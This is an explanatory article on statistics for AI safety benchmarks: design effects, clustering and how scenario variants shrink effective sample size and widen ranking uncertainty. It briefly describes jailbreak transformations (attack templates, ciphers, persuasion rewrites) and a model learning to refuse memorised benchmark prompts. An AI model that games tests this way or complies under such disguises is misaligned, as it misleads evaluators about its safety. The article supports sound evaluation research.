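# Effective sample size and ranking uncertainty in safety benchmarks built from scenario variants

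## How a few scenarios become a large benchmark

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts and a rule for marking a model's answers as safe or unsafe. Evaluators give each prompt to an AI model and report the share of its answers that are unsafe. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before deploying a model, and public leaderboards rank models on the results.

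Many of the larger benchmarks are built from a much smaller number of test situations, or scenarios. The designers write each scenario once, then turn it into many prompts, called variants, by rewording it, translating it, wrapping it in a known attack or changing its details. A model that handles one variant badly tends to handle the others badly too, so a thousand prompts built from fifty scenarios usually carry less information than a thousand unrelated ones. The effective sample size is the number of unrelated prompts that would give the same precision. It can be far smaller than the prompt count, in which case error bars calculated from the prompt count are too narrow and make rankings look more certain than they are.

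### A score and its error

The unsafe rate, or share of answers that are unsafe, is an estimate. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, treats an evaluation as an experiment whose result is a noisy estimate of something in a larger population. People usually want to know how the model behaves beyond the 400 prompts in a test set, across all the situations those prompts stand for, which statisticians call the target population. If a second team wrote another 400 prompts to the same brief, the same model would score a little higher or lower. The standard error is roughly how far a score typically falls from the true rate because of which prompts happened to be written.

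Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula. It treats the questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of questions. If every answer counts as either safe or unsafe, and the draws are independent, then a model with an unsafe rate of $p$ on $n$ prompts has the standard error

$$SE = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

Suppose a model gives 80 unsafe answers to 400 prompts. Its rate is 20%, and the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from 16.1% to 23.9%. If many teams each drew their own prompts and computed such an interval, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate. Because the number of prompts, $n$, is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts, 1,600 in this case. This makes an easy way to produce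 prompts appealing.

A NIST draft on automated benchmark evaluations recommends that evaluators quantify their uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors, according to Executive Gov. NIST, the US standards agency, took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. An error bar calculated as if every variant were an independent sample would satisfy that recommendation but still be too short.

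### Ways to multiply a scenario

The simplest way to make another prompt from a scenario is to reword it, for example as a question instead of a command, or in slang. The scenario can also be translated into another language or inserted into an attack template, which is a fixed text designed to get a model to comply, with a gap for any harmful request. The Chinese safety benchmark in *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) has a catalogue of 21 such transformations, which include templates, rewrites by a language model, and mechanical operations on the text such as reversible ciphers. Its rules exclude variants that only paraphrase the original request.

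Designers can also keep the request the same and change a fact about the situation. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, which are models that act through software tools. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to shut a computer down at midnight while it is running video-editing software. In the variant, the computer is running a monitor for an intensive care unit. Because the stakes change, these variants differ more than two paraphrases do.

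Another option is to send the same prompt again. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much, so a prompt that is refused on one run may get a helpful answer on the next. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which covers models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, the average rate of such flips rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. A single run matched the verdict from several runs 92.5% of the time.

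Repeated runs reduce only part of the error. Miller splits the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from randomness in the answers. In a worked example where question difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, running each question four times instead of once halves the variance. More runs can remove at most two thirds of the single-run variance, because the other third comes from the choice of questions and shrinks only when questions are added.

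### BBQ, SORRY-Bench and AgentHarm

Three benchmarks from 2021 to 2024 illustrate the practice. The models tested in the original papers are long out of date, but researchers still use the prompts.

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses 325 templates to test whether question-answering models rely on social stereotypes. Eleven categories have 25 templates each, and race and gender have another 25 each that use proper names. Each template describes a short scene with two people, such as a tour of two students' dorm rooms, where one student is obese and the other is not. One question invites the stereotype (whose room was sloppy?) and another reverses it. Each is asked both with and without the information that settles the answer, which makes four versions. The dorm-room template has three alternative terms for each student and puts the students in either order, so it yields 3 × 3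 × 2 × 4 = 72 questions. The whole benchmark has 58,492 questions, an average of 180 per template, slightly more than the paper's figure of "about 175".

Parrish and colleagues report that each BBQ template yields between 8 and 200 questions, but the real range appears to be wider. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) used a random sample of 200 BBQ questions, and 99 of them came from the two categories that combine race with gender or with socio-economic status. Those categories hold 50 of the 325 templates. Even at 200 questions each, 50 templates would supply only about 17% of the benchmark, so their actual yield must be much higher. A plain average over all questions therefore gives some templates several times the weight of others.

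Parrish and colleagues interpret their own scores by the number of templates rather than the number of questions. They warn that a bias score near zero reflects behaviour on just 25 templates in a category and does not prove a model unbiased. *BanglaBBQ* (2026), an adaptation to Bangladesh, uses the same scheme and expands each template into eight questions.

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) measures how often models refuse harmful requests. Its authors wrote 440 requests, 10 in each of 44 categories, all phrased as commands. They then rewrote each request in 20 ways: six writing styles, five persuasion techniques, four codes or ciphers and five languages. This added 8,800 prompts, for a total of 9,240. However, their ranking of 56 models uses only the 440 originals. They tested the rewrites on just eight models because they lacked computing power.

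On those eight, the wording strongly affected compliance. GPT-4o complied with 30% of the original requests, 95% when the user misrepresented the situation, and none when they were written in the Atbash cipher. Nonsense replies to ciphered requests also counted as refusals. *PsychoSafe* (2026) uses 19 of the 20 rewrites.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 440 prompts made from 110 malicious tasks, 10 in each of 11 categories. Each task has a detailed and an open-ended version, and each version comes with and without a hint about which software function to call first. The public test set has 264 of the prompts, or 66 tasks if the four versions of each task stay together.

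Andriushchenko and colleagues compare AgentHarm, which has "110 base and 440 augmented tasks", with specialised benchmarks of 10 to 30 tasks, and argue that a larger collection can measure finer differences between models. How much finer depends on whether one counts the base tasks or the augmented ones. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reuses the AgentHarm prompts.

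### Why designers expand

One good reason to expand scenarios into variants is that a model may refuse a request in one wording and grant it in another, as the GPT-4o figures show, and a benchmark with a single wording per request cannot detect that. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) defines safety robustness as how stable safe behaviour is when the harmful intent stays the same and only its surface form varies. Its test set has 370 requests in five forms each, for a total of 1,850 prompts. The large number of variants is justified here because the paper studies how behaviour changes between them.

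New wordings and details also give partial protection against memorisation. Once a benchmark is public, its prompts can end up in training data, and a model may learn to refuse those exact sentences. Kaur lists protection against this among the minimum requirements of an evaluation, so that a pass is evidence of a general safety property and not of having learned to pass. A model that has seen a scenario may still recognise it when it is reworded. Andriushchenko and colleagues also withheld 30% of their tasks from the public.

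Most of the large counts probably arise because variants take less work to produce than new tasks. Andriushchenko's team found that tasks generated by language models were unrealistic and of low quality, so they wrote every task by hand and had a second person review it. A program can produce variants of a finished task in seconds. But automated production can itself make variants alike. The 1,850-prompt set relies on machine translation because a well-behaved model tends to refuse to rephrase harmful requests. Three of its four reformulations use the same English–Chinese translation tools. The paper acknowledges that these shared tools account for part of the correlation among the forms.

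### Nested and crossed designs

In a crossed design, the same list of alterations applies to every scenario. SORRY-Bench, for example, combines each of 440 requests with 21 wordings, including the original. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) similarly applies changes to the instruction and to the camera image across the same 66 base scenarios for robots.

In a nested design, each scenario has its own variants. Shang and colleagues turn 157 records of agents at work into 1,249 test items, about eight per record. They choose the kinds of change from a common list but apply each kind only where it makes sense, and a language model writes each edit to fit the record. *HarnessSafe* (2026) likewise uses separate expansion rules for each family of scenarios instead of generating every possible combination.

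Many benchmarks mix crossed and nested factors. In AgentHarm, each of the 110 tasks appears with every combination of hint and level of detail, but the open-ended text is specific to each task. Repeated runs are nested regardless of how the other factors are arranged, because the third run under one combination has no special connection to the third run under another. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language-model ratings, describes a design that crosses every response with every prompt wording and every model, and nests the runs within each combination.

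The layout determines which results are likely to be correlated. In a nested design, these are mainly results from the same scenario. A crossed design adds a second grouping, by attack template, because a model that is vulnerable to one template may be vulnerable to it in many scenarios. GPT-4o's jump from 30% to 95% is an example of one property of the model showing up across hundreds of prompts. An evaluator who adds more requests to the grid learns more about that template, but nothing about how the model would respond to a template outside the list.

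### Fifty scenarios, a thousand prompts

A hypothetical benchmark has 50 scenarios, each with 20 variants of its own, for 1,000 prompts in a nested design. Five models, A to E, each answer every prompt once.

| Model | Unsafe answers out of 1,000 | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 12% |
| B | 140 | 14% |
| C | 160 | 16% |
| D | 240 | 24% |
| E | 400 | 40% |

For model A, the formula gives √(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000) = 0.0103, a standard error of about 1.0 percentage point. This naive standard error is suspect because the formula assumes 1,000 independent draws from the target population, but the designers drew 50 situations and restated each one 20 times. If A handles one scenario badly, it may fail most of that scenario's variants, and up to 20 results are then counted as separate pieces of evidence when together they provide little more than one.

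*HarnessSafe* states that cases from the same design are not statistically independent samples. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tests multilingual safety with templates that take different fillings. Templates that drew an unsafe answer with every filling were orders of magnitude more common than they would be if the fillings succeeded or failed independently.

The mathematics benchmark *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) has 100 problem templates with 20 versions of each, so a model answers 2,000 questions per language. The naive formula treats these questions as independent and gives a standard error of at most 1.1 points, whatever the model's accuracy. Accounting for the spread between templates gives 2.29 points, at least twice as much. By the same analysis, the 2,000 questions give the same precision as one question from each of about 213 templates, so the extra versions helped, but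 far less than independent questions would have. Halving the error would take roughly 400 templates with 20 versions each, and adding versions to the existing 100 would not be enough.

The ratio for model A could be smaller or larger than the ratio for mathematics problems, because it depends on how closely the 20 variants of a safety scenario agree. The design effect is the factor by which that agreement inflates the variance of a score.

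## What counts as one observation

The standard error for model A was 1.0 percentage point because the formula counted each of the 1,000 prompts as one observation. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the 12% is meant to describe. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The two need different calculations. In a benchmark built from scenario variants, "similar questions" can mean new wordings of the old situations or new situations, so there are more than two quantities to distinguish.

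### Four targets for one score

The narrowest quantity to estimate is how often model A answers the exact prompts on the list unsafely. The scenarios and variants are fixed, so only the model's partly random output could vary, and the sampled unit is the run.

A developer with a file of 50 past incidents might instead ask whether the model would repeat them under other wordings. The 50 scenarios are still fixed, but the 20 variants of each are now a sample of all the variants someone could have written.

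Most readers of a published score probably want to know how a model would perform on new scenarios of the same kind. In that case, the 50 scenarios are a sample, and the variants and runs are samples within each scenario.

The last target is the share of real conversations or tasks in which the model behaves unsafely. The units would be users and the tasks they bring, and a benchmark contains neither. The difference between 12% on a benchmark and the rate in real use is not sampling error, and it can't be estimated from the benchmark results.

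Suppose that 30% of the variance in model A's results lies between scenarios, 40% lies between variants of the same scenario, and 30% comes from randomness in the answers. The total variance of a single result is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056. With 50 scenarios and 1,000 prompts, the squared standard error is

$$SE^2 = \frac{0.30 \times 0.1056}{50} + \frac{0.40 \times 0.1056}{1000} + \frac{0.30 \times 0.1056}{1000}$$

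where the terms stand for scenarios, variants and answers, and a term drops out if the target holds that source fixed.

| Target | What could have come out differently | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| These exact prompts | Answers | 0.6 | 10.9% to 13.1% |
| New variants, same scenarios | Variants and answers | 0.9 | 10.3% to 13.7% |
| New scenarios of the same kind | Scenarios, variants and answers | 2.7 | 6.8% to 17.2% |
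| Real use | Users and their tasks | Unknown | Unknown |

The naive figure of 1.0 matches none of these. It is a little too wide for a claim about the list or about new variants, and well under half of what a claim about new scenarios needs. (One run per prompt is not enough to separate variation between variants from randomness in the answers, so an evaluator who wants the 0.6 has to run prompts more than once.)

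Papers often choose a target without saying so. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 questions derived from 21 scenarios to test agents that operate geochemistry software. In its main table, Claude Opus 4.6 without the software answers 42.0% of questions correctly, with an interval from 35.4% to 48.9% that treats the 200 questions as independent. An appendix clusters the analysis by scenario, grouping questions whose first paragraphs are identical apart from spacing. This rule is easy to apply, but it would split a scenario in two if some of its questions had a reworded opening.

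### The argument that a list needs no error bar

One can reasonably argue for ignoring sampling error. A benchmark score is defined as the unsafe rate on the benchmark's own prompts, and every model answers all of them. Sampling error comes from the part of a population that nobody examined, and here every prompt is examined. On this view, the score has no error apart from randomness in the answers, so if model A gave 120 unsafe answers and model B gave 140, A did better.

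The conclusion follows from the premises, which sometimes hold. For example, a developer who reruns last month's prompts to check whether an update broke anything wants to know how the model performs on those specific prompts.

In most other cases, the first premise misdescribes what people use the score for. Someone who picks A over B from a leaderboard will send it new requests rather than those 1,000 prompts, so "A is safer than B" is a claim about requests that nobody has written yet. One way to check is to imagine that a second team writes 50 scenarios to the same brief and B comes out ahead. If that result would make someone withdraw the claim, they were talking about new scenarios and need an error bar that covers them. Someone who would instead call the second set a different benchmark can keep the short error bar, but has to give up the general claim.

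Psychologists who study language had this dispute fifty years ago. In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Clark (1973) objected to treating the words in an experiment as the whole language. Suppose 30 people react faster to ten nouns than to ten verbs. Another 30 people would probably show the same difference on those words, but it might exist only because two of the verbs are odd, and researchers could find that out only by testing new words. Clark argued that words vary just as participants do, and that a statistical test has to account for both kinds of variation.

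Many researchers settled for two separate tests, one averaging over the words and the other over the people. Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* used simulations to estimate how often such tests find an effect that does not exist. In extreme cases, the false-positive rate of either test was at least ten times the intended rate, so a test designed for a 5% false-positive rate would have a rate of at least 50%.

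Comparing categories of harm in a safety benchmark follows the same layout as comparing nouns with verbs. In SORRY-Bench, comparing two categories means comparing ten base requests with ten others, and rewriting each request twenty ways does not add to the ten in each category.

### Scenarios that nobody drew at random

A harder objection is that a standard error can't help, even if the conclusions extend beyond the listed scenarios. A standard error estimates how much a result would vary across repeated random samples from a population. Safety researchers instead think up scenarios, discard the dull ones and try to cover every category. There is no complete list of possible scenarios, so nobody can say how likely any one of them was to be included. The "95%" in a confidence interval therefore describes a random sampling procedure that was never used.

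One answer is to define the population of questions by how the benchmark's designers work. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, describe a benchmark as the product of two stages, choosing the questions and then choosing a phrasing for each. They treat the curator's choices as defining the population, so that the questions count as independent draws from it. A standard error then indicates how far the score would move if the same people wrote another batch in the same way. This definition is close to circular, and it leaves out every scenario those people would never think of. Still, it gives the standard error a definite meaning, and a ranking that would change with a second batch from the same designers is unlikely to hold under a more demanding test.

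Jo and Wilson are stricter about phrasings, because one curator's wordings tend to resemble each other. They compared the original prompts with sets of rewordings for seven small open models on eight tasks. In 38 of the 56 comparisons, the score on the original wording differed systematically from the average over the rewordings, by up to 15 points in either direction. The objection about random drawing therefore also applies to claims about new variants, since 20 variants generated by one script are a sample only of what that script generates.

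In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, the economists Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2023) argue that clustering is needed when researchers drew some clusters and left out others. They reject the common view that correlation within clusters is itself a reason to widen the error. If researchers draw individuals at random from a whole country, the ordinary formula is correct and a clustered standard error is too wide, even though people from the same state may resemble each other. The data do not reveal whether clusters were left out, so this information "must come from outside the sample". In their 2017 draft, they ask whether the population of interest has clusters that the sample lacks. For a safety benchmark it nearly always does, since there are more than 50 situations in which a model could do harm.

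Adjusting for clustering is not always appropriate, and it can make standard errors much too large. Abadie and colleagues estimated the effect of college on earnings using US census data on 2.6 million people. Clustering by state made the standard error about 23 times larger. Their own method, which accounts for the fact that every state was in the data, gave a standard error only about three times the ordinary one.

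A safety benchmark comes close to this case when it tests a closed list. Suppose a regulation names 60 prohibited practices and each of the 50 scenarios covers a different one. Abadie and colleagues show that the correct variance is a weighted average of the variance if every cluster were in the data and the usual clustered variance. The weight on the first is the fraction of clusters observed, here 50/60. For model A's average, this weighting gives a standard error of about 1.3 points instead of 2.7.

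This does not fully answer the objection, because the theory of Abadie and colleagues also assumes that clusters are sampled at random. Designers who spread their scenarios evenly over the categories usually get a steadier score than random sampling would give, so a clustered error bar that ignores the categories is somewhat too wide. Designers who keep only the scenarios that some existing model failed shift the score itself, especially for that model, and an error bar does not capture that shift. But the objection does not justify the naive error bar, which assumes 1,000 random draws. If the objection is convincing, it is a reason to publish the score without an interval.

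### One set of results, three units

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, show how much results depend on the unit of observation when the data stay the same. They use MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with layers similar to those of safety benchmarks: 57 subjects, questions within each subject, and, in their version, 100 wordings of the prompt. They took 100 questions from each subject, which gives 570,000 graded answers for each of 15 models.

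For every pair of models, they calculated the mean difference in accuracy and tested it three times, with a single mark, a subject or a wording as the unit. The mean difference is the same in each test, but the number of units changes, and so does how much the difference varies between units. They used the test results to work out which ranks each model could hold.

When each mark counts as one observation, every model gets exactly one rank. When each subject counts as one observation, the models' rank ranges overlap, and three different models could be fourth from the top. When each wording counts as one observation, the ranking is again almost completely settled. The difference arises because the models' relative performance changes more from subject to subject than from wording to wording. The larger number of wordings does not explain it, since a random 57 of the 100 wordings gave consistent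 results.

The same thing happens within a subject. Neuhof and Benjamini had equal numbers of questions and wordings there, 100 each, and the differences between models varied more across questions than across wordings. In virology, they could distinguish hardly any model from the rest. By their criterion, 27 of the 57 subjects contributed almost nothing to distinguishing the models.

Some of the certainty in the single-mark ranking also comes from counting differences too small to matter. When Neuhof and Benjamini required a gap of more than 2 points to call one model better, the ranges overlapped whichever unit they used.

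The paper interprets its single-mark analysis as applying only to this evaluation set. Even that is imprecise, because with every prompt fixed, the only remaining source of error is randomness in the answers. The subject-level analysis also has a debatable premise, that the 57 subjects are a sample of possible subjects. A reader who cares about exactly these 57 would want to treat the subjects as fixed and the questions within them as the sample. The paper does this for individual subjects but not for the benchmark as a whole.

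The same choice arises in a safety benchmark, with harm categories in place of subjects and scenarios in place of questions. If the 44 categories of SORRY-Bench are meant as a complete list of the harms in question, the unit is the request. If the score is meant to generalize to harms outside the list, the unit is the category, and there are only 44. Treating categories as the units as a precaution makes the standard error too large when the list is complete, by the argument of Abadie and colleagues.

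### When wording is the thing being measured

Some benchmarks vary the wording to measure sensitivity to it. Even then, the observations are usually the requests, not the variants. The reformulation is like a treatment in an experiment, and the requests are like the subjects who receive it. In the test set with 370 requests in five forms each, an evaluator who wants to know how much one reformulation raises the unsafe rate subtracts the result on the original from the result on the reformulation for each request. This gives 370 differences, one per request.

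Abadie and colleagues deal mainly with treatment effects. In their formula, observing only some of the clusters adds to the error to the extent that the effect differs between clusters. The designers' choice of requests would therefore not matter if a disguise raised compliance by the same amount for every request, but it matters a great deal if the disguise works for fraud and fails for weapons.

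A claim about wordings in general also depends on the sample of wordings. For example, the claim that a model is vulnerable to persuasion in general depends partly on which persuasion techniques were sampled, and SORRY-Bench has only five.

Jo and Wilson propose measuring sensitivity as the average distance between the score on each wording and the question's mean score. This gives one value per question, so the question is the natural unit. The values ranged from 10 to 50 points for the small models and from 0 to 30 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. If each wording gets a single pass-or-fail mark and a share $p$ of them fail, the distance equals $2p(1-p)$, which cannot exceed 50 points. A model that passed or failed at random with equal probability would score close to that maximum even though the wording had no effect, so researchers need repeated runs to interpret the measure as sensitivity.

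### Failing a scenario on any variant

A stricter score counts a scenario as failed if any of its variants fails, because an attacker needs only one wording that works. Each scenario is then one observation, so 50 scenarios give 50 observations. If 20 of them fail, the failure rate is 40% and the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or 6.9 percentage points.

The 40% becomes harder to interpret. Suppose each variant has a 5% chance of failing, and one failure is enough to fail the scenario. If a scenario's 20 variants fail independently, the scenario fails with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If they always fail together, the probability is 5%. The score therefore depends on how many variants the designers wrote and how different they made them. Adding variants can raise the score but never lower it, and the same is true of adding runs if one bad run counts as a failure. Grading errors also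 accumulate. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, independently each time, a model that never misbehaves would fail 18% of scenarios.

Counting a scenario as failed if any of its variants fails makes sense for a fixed catalogue of attacks, where the score is the share of scenarios that at least one listed attack can break. The score is only a lower bound on the share that *some* possible wording could break. Benchmarks with different numbers of variants per scenario can be compared only after their scores are adjusted to a common number. For example, if a scenario failed on 2 of its 20 variants, a random five of those variants would include at least one failure with probability 1 − (15 × 14)/(20 × 19), or 45%. Averaging this probability over all scenarios gives the benchmark's expected score with five variants each.

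The average failure rate and the any-failure score, which counts a scenario as failed if any variant fails, can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose a benchmark has 50 scenarios with 20 variants each. A model that fails every variant of only five scenarios scores 10% on both measures. A model that fails two variants in each of 40 scenarios has a better average, at 8%, but 80% of its scenarios count as failed. Both rankings are valid because the average applies to a user who tries one wording, while the any-failure score applies to someone who keeps trying.

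### Equal scenarios or equal prompts

When every scenario has the same number of variants, averaging over prompts and averaging over scenarios give the same figure. Often the number of variants differs between scenarios, as it does between the templates in BBQ, and the evaluator has to choose between the two averages.

Suppose ten scenarios have 60 variants each and another 40 have ten each, for a total of 1,000 prompts. A model is unsafe on 30% of the prompts from the large scenarios and 5% of those from the small ones. Its unsafe rate is 20% when averaged over all prompts, but 10% when averaged within each scenario first and then over the 50 scenarios.

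Jo and Wilson average within each question first, so that every question counts equally, and Neuhof and Benjamini weighted their subjects equally by taking 100 questions from each. Equal weighting is the sensible default if a scenario has 60 variants only because its template had more blanks to fill. Weighting each scenario by its number of prompts suits a benchmark whose designers deliberately gave common situations more variants. If the designers know how common each situation is, though, they can weight by frequency directly, whatever the number of variants. They could also give more weight to scenarios where a failure would do more harm.

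The weights determine what the score estimates, but they do not make the variants independent. For a claim about new scenarios, each scenario therefore still counts as one observation, whichever average is used. When the two averages are as far apart as 20% and 10%, both are worth publishing, because readers can see from the gap that ten scenarios supply most of the failures.

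## Effective sample size and the design effect

For a claim about new scenarios, model A's 1,000 answers are worth at least 50 independent observations and at most 1,000. The number depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of the variance in results that lies between scenarios. The last section assumed ρ = 0.3, but the running example uses ρ = 0.4 from here on.

ρ is also the correlation between two results from the same scenario, which makes it easier to picture. If a model's unsafe rate is p and it fails one variant, the chance that it fails another variant of that scenario is p + ρ(1 − p). For model A, this is 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.88, or 47%. With ρ = 0 it would be 12%, the same as for any other prompt, and with ρ = 1 the second failure would be certain.

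### Deriving the design effect

Each result counts as 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. A single result has variance σ² = p(1 − p), which is 0.1056 for model A. The benchmark score is the sum of all n results divided by n. The variance of a sum is the sum of its terms' variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair of distinct terms. If the results are independent, these covariances are zero and the variance of the score is σ²/n, the square of the naive standard error.

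Two variants of the same scenario have covariance ρσ². Each of a scenario's m results can be paired with m − 1 others, which makes m(m − 1) ordered pairs. The sum of the results for one scenario therefore has the variance

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

If the S scenarios are independent of each other, their variances add up, which multiplies this by S. Dividing the total by the number of prompts, Sm, divides its variance by (Sm)². The variance of the score is then

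$$\frac{\sigma^2}{Sm}\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

The part before the bracket is the naive variance, and the bracket is the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965 for surveys that interview several people from the same household or district. Dividing the number of prompts, n, by the design effect gives the effective sample size, n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

In the running example, the 50 scenarios each have 20 × 19 ordered pairs, or 19,000 in total. Each pair contributes 0.4σ², so together they add 7,600σ² to the 1,000σ² from the individual results. The variance is therefore 8.6 times as large as the naive formula gives, and the 1,000 prompts give about as much precision as 116 independent ones. The standard error grows by the square root of 8.6, from 1.0 to 3.0 percentage points, and the 95% interval for model A runs from 6.1% to 17.9%.

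*Who Gets Named* (2026), which studies when language models name individual people, applies the same formula to 120 prompts answered 20 times each. Its ρ of 0.258 gives a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers have an effective sample size of 407.

A small ρ can still matter when scenarios have many variants. With BBQ's average of 180 questions per template, a ρ of 0.05 would give a design effect of about 10.

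### The ceiling on what variants can add

The variance can also be written as

$$\sigma^2\left[\frac{\rho}{S}+\frac{1-\rho}{Sm}\right]$$

Adding variants to each scenario shrinks only the second term. The variance stays above ρσ²/S however many variants there are, so the effective sample size stays below S/ρ. For 50 scenarios and ρ = 0.4, that limit is 125.

| Scenarios | Variants each | Prompts | Effective sample size | Standard error at 12% (points) |
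|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 6 | 300 | 100 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 116 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 120 | 3.0 |
| 50 | No limit | No limit | 125 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 217 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 233 | 2.1 |

Doubling the variants raises the effective size from 116 to 120, while doubling the scenarios raises it to 233. Most of the gain from adding variants comes from the first few. Reaching an effective size of N requires N(1 − ρ)/(S − Nρ) variants per scenario. That is six variants for an effective size of 100, 36 for 120 and 186 for 124. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same expression for a single cluster and notes that the required number of variants becomes infinite when N reaches the ceiling.

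Effective sample size also levels off when a language model rates the same item repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, on one dataset, ten ratings from the model whose ratings agreed least with one another were equivalent to 1.81 independent ratings. The fitted limit for any number of ratings was 1.99.

Writing many variants can still be a sensible use of a budget, because they are cheap. For a fixed budget, the best number of variants per scenario is √[(1 − ρ)/ρ × (cost of a scenario / cost of a variant)]. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) reviews this calculation for medical trials that assign whole clinics or schools to a treatment. With ρ = 0.4, a scenario that costs 100 times as much as a variant should have about 12 variants. Twenty would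 be best if a scenario cost about 270 times as much, which is plausible when experts write the scenarios and a script writes the variants.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the formula on a language model's answers to templated mathematics problems. Each simulated evaluation had 100 problems, drawn either from 100 templates or from ten templates with ten versions each. Using a ρ estimated from other questions, the formula predicted that the score would vary 2.77 times as much with ten templates as with 100, but the measured ratio was 3.52. Qiu attributes the gap to the 100-template evaluations, which each used a large share of the available templates and so varied less than they would have with an unlimited supply. Correcting for this raised the prediction to 3.49.

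### Adding repeated runs

When an evaluator runs each variant several times, results cluster at two levels, because runs of one variant resemble each other more than runs of two variants of the same scenario. With S scenarios, V variants of each and R runs of each variant, the three-part sum from the last section becomes

$$SE^2=\frac{\sigma^2_{scenario}}{S}+\frac{\sigma^2_{variant}}{SV}+\frac{\sigma^2_{run}}{SVR}$$

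Each source of variance is divided by the number of times the evaluator sampled it.

Within-scenario variance makes up 60% of model A's total. If it splits equally between variants and runs, running every prompt five times would lower the standard error from 3.01 to 2.97 points and raise the effective sample size from 116 to 120. This would take 5,000 calls instead of 1,000.

Rutterford and colleagues give an equivalent design effect for pupils in classrooms in schools. In this report's notation, it is 1 + R(V − 1)ρ₁ + (R − 1)ρ₂, where ρ₁ is the correlation between runs of different variants of a scenario (0.4) and ρ₂ is the correlation between runs of the same variant (0.7). With five runs per variant, the design effect is 41.8, and the effective sample size is again 5,000/41.8 ≈ 120.

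*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 16 models attempted 99 programming problems five times under each of two prompts. For a claim about new problems, running each problem an unlimited number of times instead of once would narrow the median model's confidence interval by at most 14%. The experiment used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and repetition would help more at a higher temperature.

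Repetition is more useful for finding where the variance comes from. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, attribute up to half of a model's variance on standard benchmarks to harmless changes in the prompt, such as typos and paraphrases. They treat this share as an upper bound because they ran each prompt only once. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends reporting the variance components as well as the variance of an average over a given number of runs, so that readers can calculate the error for any other number of runs.

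The three-term formula assumes a nested design. If every scenario appears in the same 20 attack templates, the formula needs another term to support claims about new templates. This term is the between-template variance divided by 20, and it does not shrink when scenarios are added. Averaging over prompts also does not remove the effect of choices that stay fixed throughout. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists the temperature and the scoring method among these choices, and advises evaluators to repeat the analysis with other choices and report how much the result changes.

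### Scenarios with different numbers of variants

Large scenarios contain a disproportionate number of correlated pairs. If the earlier benchmark's 1,000 prompts were divided unevenly among its 50 scenarios, with 60 variants in each of ten scenarios and ten in each of the other 40, the number of ordered pairs within scenarios would rise from 19,000 to 39,000. With ρ = 0.4, the design effect would be 16.6 and the effective size would fall from 116 to 60.

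The general formula replaces m with the sum of the squared scenario sizes divided by the number of prompts. This is the average size of the scenario containing a randomly chosen prompt, and in this example it is 40, twice the plain average of 20. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calls the plain average a reasonable approximation. Rutterford and colleagues warn that using it understates the sample size needed, and they recommend a correction when the standard deviation of the sizes exceeds 23% of their mean, compared with 100% here.

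Most of the loss in effective sample size comes from large scenarios dominating the average. If the evaluator gives the 50 scenarios equal weight, the effective sample size is about 111.

These figures assume that large and small scenarios have the same underlying unsafe rate. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, looked at a dataset of 25,028 rows from 500 questions, in which questions with more rows tended to have lower scores. The formula predicted that clustering would multiply the standard deviation of the quantity under study by 5.55, but redrawing whole questions from the data gave a factor of 4.46.

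### Estimating ρ from the results

Suppose that model A gave no unsafe answers in 34 scenarios, five out of 20 in each of another 12, and 15 out of 20 in each of the remaining four, for a total of 120 unsafe answers. The usual way to estimate ρ is a one-way analysis of variance, which compares the variation between scenarios with the variation within them.

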